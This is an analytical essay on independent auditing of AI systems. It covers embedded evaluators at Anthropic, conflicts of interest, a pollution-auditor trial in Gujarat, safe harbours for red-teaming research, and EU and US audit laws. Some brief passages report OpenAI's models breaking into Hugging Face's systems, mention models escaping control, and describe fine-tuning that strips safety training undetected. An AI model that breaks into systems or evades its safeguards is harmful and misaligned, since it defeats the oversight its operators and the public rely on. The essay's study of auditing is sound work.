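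The Forum also lets developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how much to involve them. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers largely control the process, including what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns. In their view, even an invited evaluator unpaid by the developer may face limits on what they can report.

Developers also know much less about how people use their models than about the models themselves. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish upstream information, about how a developer built a model, from downstream information, about what happens when people use it. Deployers hold most of the downstream information, but often nobody collects it, even when the developer runs the product itself.

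The developer also has a financial conflict of interest. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion, while its chief executive was proposing how the industry should check itself. Karpf grants that the chief executive's concern about risk is genuine. But a conflict of interest doesn't require dishonesty. A team that hopes for a good result may stop looking once it gets one, and OpenAI's decision to trust favourable numbers over its testers' unease about GPT-4o looks like an example.

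### Outside evaluators with an employee's access

In autumn 2026, several developers tried to keep the advantages of inside knowledge while reducing this conflict. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. To let others verify the slowdown, he proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess finished models and the training process.

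Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI made a similar commitment the same month. On 29 September, companies including Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced its first partner for embedded evaluation on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), a specialist AI business within the consulting firm Accenture will attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

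Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reports that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models had broken into that summer.

Unlike someone who queries a public product, these evaluators can watch a model develop during training and question the people who make decisions about it. Critics doubt that this amounts to independent oversight. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight, and others have made more specific objections about evaluators' authority, their closeness to staff and their business interests.

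#### Authority

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too closely tied to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weak on authority, because bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't remove them. An embedded evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company and perhaps the public, but can't stop a release. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* claims that, as far as its author knows, no company has ever had to block, postpone or restrict a model because of an outside evaluation.

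Anthropic says that evaluators make its accountability easier to verify, but that it still makes its own decisions and remains responsible for the safety of its models. That is a fair description of an auditor's job, since financial auditors don't run the companies they audit either. But financial auditors usually work under laws that the audited company can't cancel, whereas Anthropic's commitment is voluntary. Amodei has since proposed legislation, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among the proposal's principles. A law could prevent companies from revoking evaluators' access, depending on what it let evaluators demand.

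#### Closeness to the staff

Embedding may also make evaluators less critical. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who thinks auditors mainly need access to people, told Krywko that auditors with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks find it harder to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

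METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluators and developers often move in the same circles and think about risk in similar ways. An evaluator who is willing to criticise a developer might then still overlook the same things the developer does.

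METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's safety arguments is some evidence against the most pessimistic view. But its engagements were short, and nobody yet knows how evaluators will behave after two years in the same office. Chiodo's two positions are also hard to reconcile, because an auditor can't spend much time with staff without getting to know them. Rotating people between companies might help, but auditors would lose some of the knowledge that embedding is supposed to provide.

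#### Other business with the developer

Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, a dedicated practice built around its Claude models, and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture earns money when businesses trust Claude enough to adopt it, so a damaging evaluation could hurt its own sales.

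On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition is that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it evaluates. Accenture appears not to meet this condition. Under Anthropic's narrower criteria on this point, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could meet those criteria and still profit from Claude's success.

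Anthropic argues that Accenture's experience of helping businesses and governments deploy AI will improve its evaluations. It may well do so, since many evaluators of frontier AI know little about the settings where people use models. But the same kind of work gives Accenture a stake in the results. METR has no comparable sales to protect, but it knows much less about how a bank or a hospital uses Claude. Using several evaluators, as Anthropic plans to, makes sense if each reports separately and readers know about each one's conflicts of interest.

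### What the evaluators may publish

A hospital can't use an audit finding that the developer keeps private. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators would have the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Chiodo told Krywko that a company whose first proposal reserves the right to hold things back has already lost on safety. Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be more political and commercial than technical. By October, Reuters was reporting a fight within the industry over what the reviews would make public. Kalkar and colleagues see these tensions as a threat to the evaluations' independence.

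In reply, Anthropic says that some of the information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators are meant to solve this problem by examining the confidential material and publishing their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that transparency alone can't establish justified trust because many relevant details are legitimately confidential.

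The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Even the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories would allow redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Their main differences with Amodei are that they want a time limit on the redaction process and narrower confidentiality agreements. They also want evaluators to be free to speak directly to the company's board and to publish disagreements with one another or with the company's staff.

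It is harder to settle who decides whether a passage is truly sensitive. A company could call almost anything it knows "proprietary", including the evidence that would make an unfavourable finding convincing. Anthropic may not have redacted METR's study of Anthropic's research automation to hide bad news, but readers can't check whether it did.

For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions rest on non-public evidence, so that readers can tell how much they are taking on trust. Readers still can't check that evidence themselves.

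### Who pays the auditor

Each source of funding for audits causes a different problem. When the audited company pays, the auditor has a reason to please it. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

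Shopping around can distort results even when every auditor is honest. As an invented example, suppose that five auditors each have a 20% chance of missing a serious fault, independently of one another. A company that has to accept whichever auditor it gets has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it can hire all five and publish only the report it likes best, the chance that at least one misses the fault is

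1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

The New York employers who paid for bias audits and then didn't post them were using a similar freedom.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the law require frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, that evaluator would have no financial ties to the developer, and a system of ratings and assignments would prevent companies from picking the most lenient one. The Accenture arrangement falls well short of this proposal. Anthropic can reasonably say that no such system exists yet, but it could have chosen a first partner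 with which it had no joint business.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One of Desai's examples is an evaluator that helped design the controls it later approves. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

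Donations let an auditor work without payment from the company it audits. METR says that donations from foundations, individuals, pooled funds and other sources fund its work, with some support from the British government's AI Security Institute. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Anthropic and Accenture's combined planned spending would average at least $400 million a year, so company money could soon shape much of the field.

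But donors have their own views. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good and has funded much work on catastrophic risks from AI. The paper also describes a revolving door, with the same people appearing at several evaluators, and cites an evaluation group's chief executive who used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism.

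This conflict differs from Accenture's because a donor who worries about catastrophe has no obvious reason to want a flattering report on Anthropic. But the donor may influence which questions evaluators ask. An evaluator whose funders care most about AI escaping human control will probably not spend its time checking whether a hiring tool rejects older applicants.

### A randomised trial of auditors in Gujarat

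The best evidence on whether payment changes what auditors report comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the regulator, and the plants chose and paid the auditors themselves.

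The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system with several changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Other technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

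The old system was producing largely false reports. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the repeated measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors hadn't really taken them.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

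The trial shows that changing an auditor's incentives can change what the auditor reports, and even what the audited company does. But the researchers introduced central payment, random assignment and repeated measurements together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Adopting only central payment for AI audits might bring a much smaller benefit.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the results to foundation models. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a second technician can show that the first was wrong. Forecasts of catastrophe have no equivalent limit or method, but someone could recheck a random sample of a model audit's factual findings, such as the results of a fixed set of tests.

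Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to inspect them, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers and few evaluators who can examine them in depth. If only three evaluators were qualified, a developer would soon know them all. The plants also had reason to care about truthful reports because the regulator could punish them and, in extreme cases, close them. A frontier developer that got a bad report from METR would be embarrassed but would usually face no comparable penalty.

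The Gujarat trial seems to apply better to hiring tools. New York has many employers, a fixed formula for the impact ratio and a regulator that can impose fines. It could assign auditors at random, pay them from fees and have a second auditor recalculate a sample of the results. The State Comptroller's review has already shown that a second look can find a lot. Most of the recent argument about auditors' independence concerns frontier developers, but the Gujarat evidence is more useful for audits of deployed applications.

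### Downstream developers and deployers

A downstream developer such as Epic knows its own prompts and can compare many customers, which neither OpenAI nor a single hospital can do. If doctors at 30 hospitals delete the same kind of sentence from their drafts, Epic could notice and change the prompt. Like OpenAI, Epic has a product to sell and so has a similar conflict of interest, but evaluators give it far less attention.

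The deployer has the best view of what happens to people. It can also usually stop using a product, so it has more immediate control over its own patients' or applicants' exposure than any outside auditor. But its interests are mixed. A hospital wants to avoid injuring patients, but the manager who bought the software may not want to report that it saves no time.

Lack of skill is often a larger obstacle than conflict of interest, and the hospitals with the least money test their tools the least. Even a skilled deployer depends on its suppliers for information. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to require developers to share upstream information with those who evaluate deployed systems, under suitable security rules. Each party would receive the findings relevant to its own system without the other's secrets. For example, a hospital could learn how a model performs on the hospital's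 messages without seeing the model's weights.

Contracts could already achieve some of this. A large hospital group could refuse to buy a product unless the supplier gave an auditor access to the prompts and advance notice of model changes. A small clinic probably couldn't, because it depends on Epic's records software more than Epic depends on its business.

### Regulators

A regulator doesn't sell the product, and it has powers no other auditor has, such as demanding documents under threat of a penalty. But it needs staff who know what to ask for, and the information has to exist in a usable form.

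Even a public auditor with legal powers may not get that information. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's Office of the Auditor General tried to examine an algorithmic system used by the state's unemployment agency. The Auditor General had authority over the agency, but the agency depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to answer requests for data, and failed to provide credible, complete and timely data. A health inspector who asked the Groningen hospital for the tool's prompts might face a similar problem.

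Expertise is scarce too. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2023) found that only 0.7% of new AI PhDs in North America went to work for governments in 2021, compared with about 65% who joined companies. That figure is several years old, but competition for staff has hardly eased since. Kalkar and colleagues mention government salary caps as one reason the body that oversees auditors might do better outside government.

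Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Most regulators are far from meeting this standard. For a frontier developer, it would require specialists in training data, security and large computing systems, among others. A regulator of hiring tools doesn't need all of these specialists to check an impact ratio, but it does need someone who can tell when an auditor has used made-up applicants.

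Britain's AI Security Institute employs technical specialists and has tested many frontier models, but it relies on developers' cooperation. In *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute explains that it needs enough time to test a model, check the quality of the results and report back before release. It was considering running most of its tests on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the developer would release, although nobody has settled how similar the two must be. It also wanted guarantees that companies would not record its tests.

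If the institute had the legal power to delay a release, it wouldn't have to fit its work into the time the developer allowed. New York City's hiring regulator has legal powers but has lacked the expertise to use them well. Lending the institute's staff to sector regulators might be quicker than building an AI team in each one, though an agency can fail to use the help available to it, as happened in New York.

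Regulators can also have conflicts of interest. An agency that has approved a product may be reluctant to find fault with it later, and a government that wants AI investment may prefer inspectors who don't publicize problems. Public auditors such as New York's Comptroller are valuable partly because they can examine the regulator.

### Outside researchers and the safe-harbour proposal

Academics and independent researchers often have the least access, but they can choose questions that neither a company nor a donor has thought of. They have their own bias toward finding faults, because a surprising fault is easier to publish than a clean result. Still, an employer or a vendor would find it hard to influence them, and they did much of the work on New York's audits and the sepsis model.

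Researchers who audit a model without the company's invitation are in a weaker legal position than invited auditors. To find out whether a chatbot will give dangerous instructions, a researcher usually has to ask for them, which the company's terms of service may forbid. The company can close the researcher's account, and the researcher may worry about a lawsuit under American laws against hacking or bypassing digital locks. Most researchers can't afford to defend themselves in court, even if they would win.

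In 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing faults responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for such research (a technical safe harbour). Several hundred people signed a letter in support. Companies could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualifies, or provide an independent appeal, so that they couldn't simply exclude their critics.

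After seeing an early draft of the safe harbour proposal, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to some research on model safety, although the exact scope remained unclear. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting generative AI research from the ban on circumventing digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' main obstacles were account suspensions and terms of service, which the ban doesn't govern. A safe harbour from the companies would address both.

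Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing confidential user data. The promise covers only these developers' most capable models.

Even evaluators whom companies invite in still face this problem. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories ask for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Researchers whom no company has invited need both protections more. The signatories also treat embedded evaluation as an addition to wider access for independent researchers, not a replacement for it.

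Most of these promises concern foundation models, while someone testing a recruitment website has to deal with the website's owner. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles to find out whether job websites discriminated. A US federal court in Washington concluded that breaking such websites' terms of service would not in itself be a crime under the main federal hacking law. The websites could still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

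A safe harbour protects researchers who test systems they can already reach. Anyone can open an account with a public chatbot, and a researcher can pose as an applicant on a job website. But to log in to a hospital's records system and try the drafting tool, an outsider would need permission from the hospital and probably from Epic.

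## What the law requires of developers, deployers and regulators

An outsider needs permission to test the drafting tool inside a hospital. A legislature could give auditors the right to do so, but few have. Most AI laws leave assessment to the company that makes the model or the product, and only some give anyone else the power to check it. A developer's assessment usually doesn't relieve its customers or a regulator of their own duties, though laws differ on this.

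### General-purpose models in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build on them. It calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and their developers "providers". It places the heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

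*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) identifies three parties that may evaluate a model under the EU AI Act: the provider, the European Commission's AI Office, and independent experts working for the AI Office. Only the provider must do so. The AI Office can evaluate a model when the provider's documents don't establish whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand information and access to the model. The Commission can require safety measures, take a model off the market, or fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An embedded evaluator such as METR has none of these powers.

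The Act doesn't require providers to hire outside evaluators, but those that sign the safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice promise to bring in qualified independent ones. A signatory is exempt if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one already assessed, or if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified. The second exception could apply fairly often while so few evaluators exist.

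A provider must also give documentation to companies that plan to build its model into their own AI systems. In the Groningen chain, OpenAI would have to give this to Epic but not to the hospital. The Act's minimum list covers the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements and the kind of data used to train it. It does not include the results of the provider's evaluations, which the AI Office can request. Epic could therefore receive everything the Act requires and still not know how often the model makes mistakes in medical Dutch.

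The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as GPT-4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### High-risk systems and the organisations that use them

The Act's other main set of duties covers "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems qualify because of their use, such as marking exams, scoring people's credit or hiring, so software that ranks job applicants is high-risk. Others qualify because they are part of a product that already needs outside safety approval, as many medical devices do. The Groningen tool drafts replies to patients, which is not on the list of uses, so it probably isn't high-risk unless it counts as a medical device.

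Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider does this alone. A notified body, an outside organisation that a national government authority approves to check products, is involved only for some biometric systems and for products whose existing safety rules require one. A company can therefore sell a hiring tool to European employers based on its own assessment, while an employer in New York City needs an independent audit, though a much narrower one, to use such a tool.

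Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs and report serious problems. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. Ordinary private employers don't have to make this assessment.

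The Act lets a deployer rely "in similar cases" on an impact assessment that the provider has already made, if the deployer updates anything that has changed. This saves a small town or a public hospital a lot of work, but how useful the assessment is depends on how similar the cases are. Even within the Groningen hospital, neurologists and oncologists used the same tool so differently that an assessment of one department would have been a poor guide to the other. The deployer can't rely on the provider for its remaining duties, because a vendor can't supervise a hospital's staff as they use the system.

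National authorities check high-risk systems after they reach the market. If an authority can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. Michigan's Auditor General had no such help and depended on a state agency's supplier for data.

Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

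### When a company that changes a model or system becomes its provider

A European company can take on a provider's duties without training a model from scratch. For example, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially changes one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. An employer that starts using a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider this way, and would then have to do the conformity assessment that the chatbot's maker had not done.

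A company can also become a provider under the Act by modifying a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how large the change must be. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, asked for more clarity and noted that the AI Office expected very few downstream developers to be covered. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 then set an indicative threshold, under which a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Even then, its duties cover only the modification.

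Few companies will reach that threshold. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, it would be 10²⁵. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. If cost is a fair guide to computing power, fine-tuning this model would typically take under 3 × 10²³ operations, less than 3% of the threshold. Yet most of the cheap modifications studied in that research improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a modification changes what a model can do. Epic's prompts involved no training, so no threshold based on training compute would cover them.

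### Illinois, California and New York

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three American state laws on frontier developers. All three impose their main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents, within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

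| Law | Main duties apply from | Independent audit | Deadline for other serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Not required | 15 days | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Not required | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2028 (registration from January 2027) | Every year | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

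In California and New York, a developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it can decide how much to involve them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups California's law with New York's and parts of the EU's because all of them generally rely on developers to assess themselves and publish the results.

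In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact an AI safety law and, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the first to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

The audit under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is narrower than summaries of the law can make it sound. The auditor examines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the regular risk summaries sent to the state and a ban on misleading statements about risk. The duty to report incidents is in another section, which the audit doesn't have to cover. The developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous, so a company with lax thresholds could pass the audit by following them. The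 auditor may recommend improvements, but only to how the company ensures compliance.

The auditor must have experience working with experts on frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". The ban would clearly cover an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but it's less clear that it would cover Accenture, whose joint business with Anthropic gives it a reason to want Claude to sell.

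The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The Act doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to test models or interview staff, although it requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, which would be hard to produce from documents alone. An audit under this law could therefore be anything from a document review, like METR's early work on Anthropic, to a much more thorough investigation.

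The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and must explain what kind of material it removed and why. The state agency and the attorney general may also ask for the report, but they are entitled only to a redacted version, which is an odd limit on the officials who enforce the law. A developer could remove a passage as a trade secret, and the attorney general might have to go to court to find out whether the passage contained evidence of a violation.

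The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the audit duty applies. The amount of the fine depends on how serious the violation is. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit (AAL-2) would cost $1 million or more, so a first-time offender might pay no more in fines than the audit would have cost. Most frontier developers will probably comply, since they also have reputations to protect, but the fine alone gives them little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

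The three laws hardly deal with developers' customers, and none makes a developer's assessment, or its audit, a substitute for a customer's own checks. In Illinois, a "catastrophic risk" involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps someone build a weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or serious crime, or escapes control. A drafting tool that gave bad advice to 500 patients one at a time would fall outside this definition, as would a hiring tool that rejected older applicants. The Illinois Act also gives "deploy" a different meaning. A developer deploys a model by making it available to others, so OpenAI would count as deploying GPT-4, but the Groningen hospital would not.

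### Verification organisations in California and Connecticut

California passed two more laws in September 2026, both about auditors. *SB 813*, as reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organisations. That deadline is for the agency's preparations, although Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as the year by which organisations must be designated. Designated organisations may accept payment from the companies they assess, at market rates and regardless of the outcome.

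SB 813 doesn't require any developer or deployer to hire one of these organisations. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of it under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This applies to companies that develop, modify or use AI, so a hospital could present an audit of its own tool as evidence of care. It might also try to present the developer's audit of the underlying model, but a court could reasonably give that less weight because it would not have covered the hospital's prompts or staff.

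The companion law requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from then on only registered auditors may sell or carry out certain audits. SB 813 defines these as audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This rule is broader than the Illinois wording and would be harder to reconcile with a joint business like Accenture's. Accountants and accounting firms can qualify for an exemption from some of these rules because another state board already regulates them.

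The legislature weakened AB 1405 in one respect before passing it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer could therefore give it a favourable report and apply for a job there immediately afterwards.

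Connecticut is piloting verification organisations on a smaller scale. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a law passed in May 2026 lets the state select up to five expert-led organisations to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Virginia has ordered a study, which the Transparency Coalition expects to lead to a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

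These laws provide for auditors before creating much demand for them, which may be the right order because Illinois will need qualified auditors in 2028 and there are few today. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's laws were a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### Colorado's retreat from impact assessments

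Colorado came closest to requiring American deployers to assess AI in general. Its 2024 law covered systems that play a substantial part in "consequential decisions", such as those on jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. Deployers would have had to complete an annual impact assessment, and developers would have had to supply the documentation for it. A deployer with fewer than 50 employees could have relied on the developer's own assessment if it met certain conditions, such as not training the system on its own data. Few other American provisions let a developer's assessment replace a deployer's, and this one applied to the deployers least able to check whether the assessment suited them.

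The legislature postponed the law and then, in 2026, replaced it before it took effect with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the impact assessments. Developers must still document a tool's intended uses and known limits for deployers. Deployers must tell people that they are using an automated tool, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct wrong data and ask for human review.

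Unlike New York City's hiring law, these rights could help a rejected applicant who suspects an error. But if a tool advances 21% of women and 30% of men, an applicant cannot see that disparity from an explanation of her own case, and Colorado no longer requires the employer to look for it.

### The White House accord and the federal bills

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord originally had no dates. In December they agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

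- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies are hiring auditors a month before the standards are due. That could be useful if the auditors can criticise the drafts, though an auditor who helps to write a standard is then poorly placed to judge it. Stan points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

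The accord also seems unlikely to satisfy the Illinois Act, because its promise to hire an auditor is voluntary. A developer can comply with the Act by following federal rules instead, but only if the state agency finds that those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

Kalkar and colleagues describe two federal proposals from the summer of 2026, neither of which has become law. As introduced in July, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by verification organisations that the Department of Commerce licenses. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have a federal centre for AI standards license organisations to assess frontier models. Both proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk, so they would give a hospital or an employer little help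 with its own AI application.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether 20 of them, counting the EU as one, had adopted or proposed provisions by 30 July 2026 in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

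Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and 11 have them in all four. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and only five jurisdictions have more than one provision in every area. The EU is the only one of the 20 that legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, though the study leaves out the United States and China. Several governments have set up bodies that can evaluate models, but almost none of them can act on what they find.

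Where binding duties exist, they mostly fall on deployers, buyers, online platforms and companies already under supervision, such as banks. American state laws on frontier AI do nearly the reverse, regulating developers but not their customers. Schwab and colleagues argue that duties on developers and duties on deployers can't straightforwardly substitute for each other. A bank supervisor can require a bank to test its chatbot, but usually can't make a foreign developer explain how it trained the model.

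Schwab and colleagues report a disagreement over whether the EU's rules will help customers elsewhere, as its privacy law did. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give full documentation only to European customers, because separate paperwork is cheap. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and making a less safe version for other markets would cost more than it saved.

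Both could be right about different things. A hospital in Kenya might well get a model with the same safeguards as a hospital in the Netherlands does, but its supplier might never see the documentation. If so, Europe's rules would help protect people elsewhere from dangers built into the model, but would help much less with the local problems that a deployer has to find for itself.

### Whether to regulate downstream developers

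Legislators have done least about the companies that modify models, which come between the developer and the deployer. Williams and colleagues set out three options: regulate these companies directly, require the original developer to limit the risks from these companies' modifications, or pass no new rules and rely on guidance and existing liability law.

If legislators regulate only a model's original developer, a customer can cancel out the benefit, because modifying a model can easily undo the developer's safety work. Several studies have cheaply removed a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-4 to obey harmful instructions, and OpenAI's checks on the data didn't detect this. Companies can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless, commonly used data.

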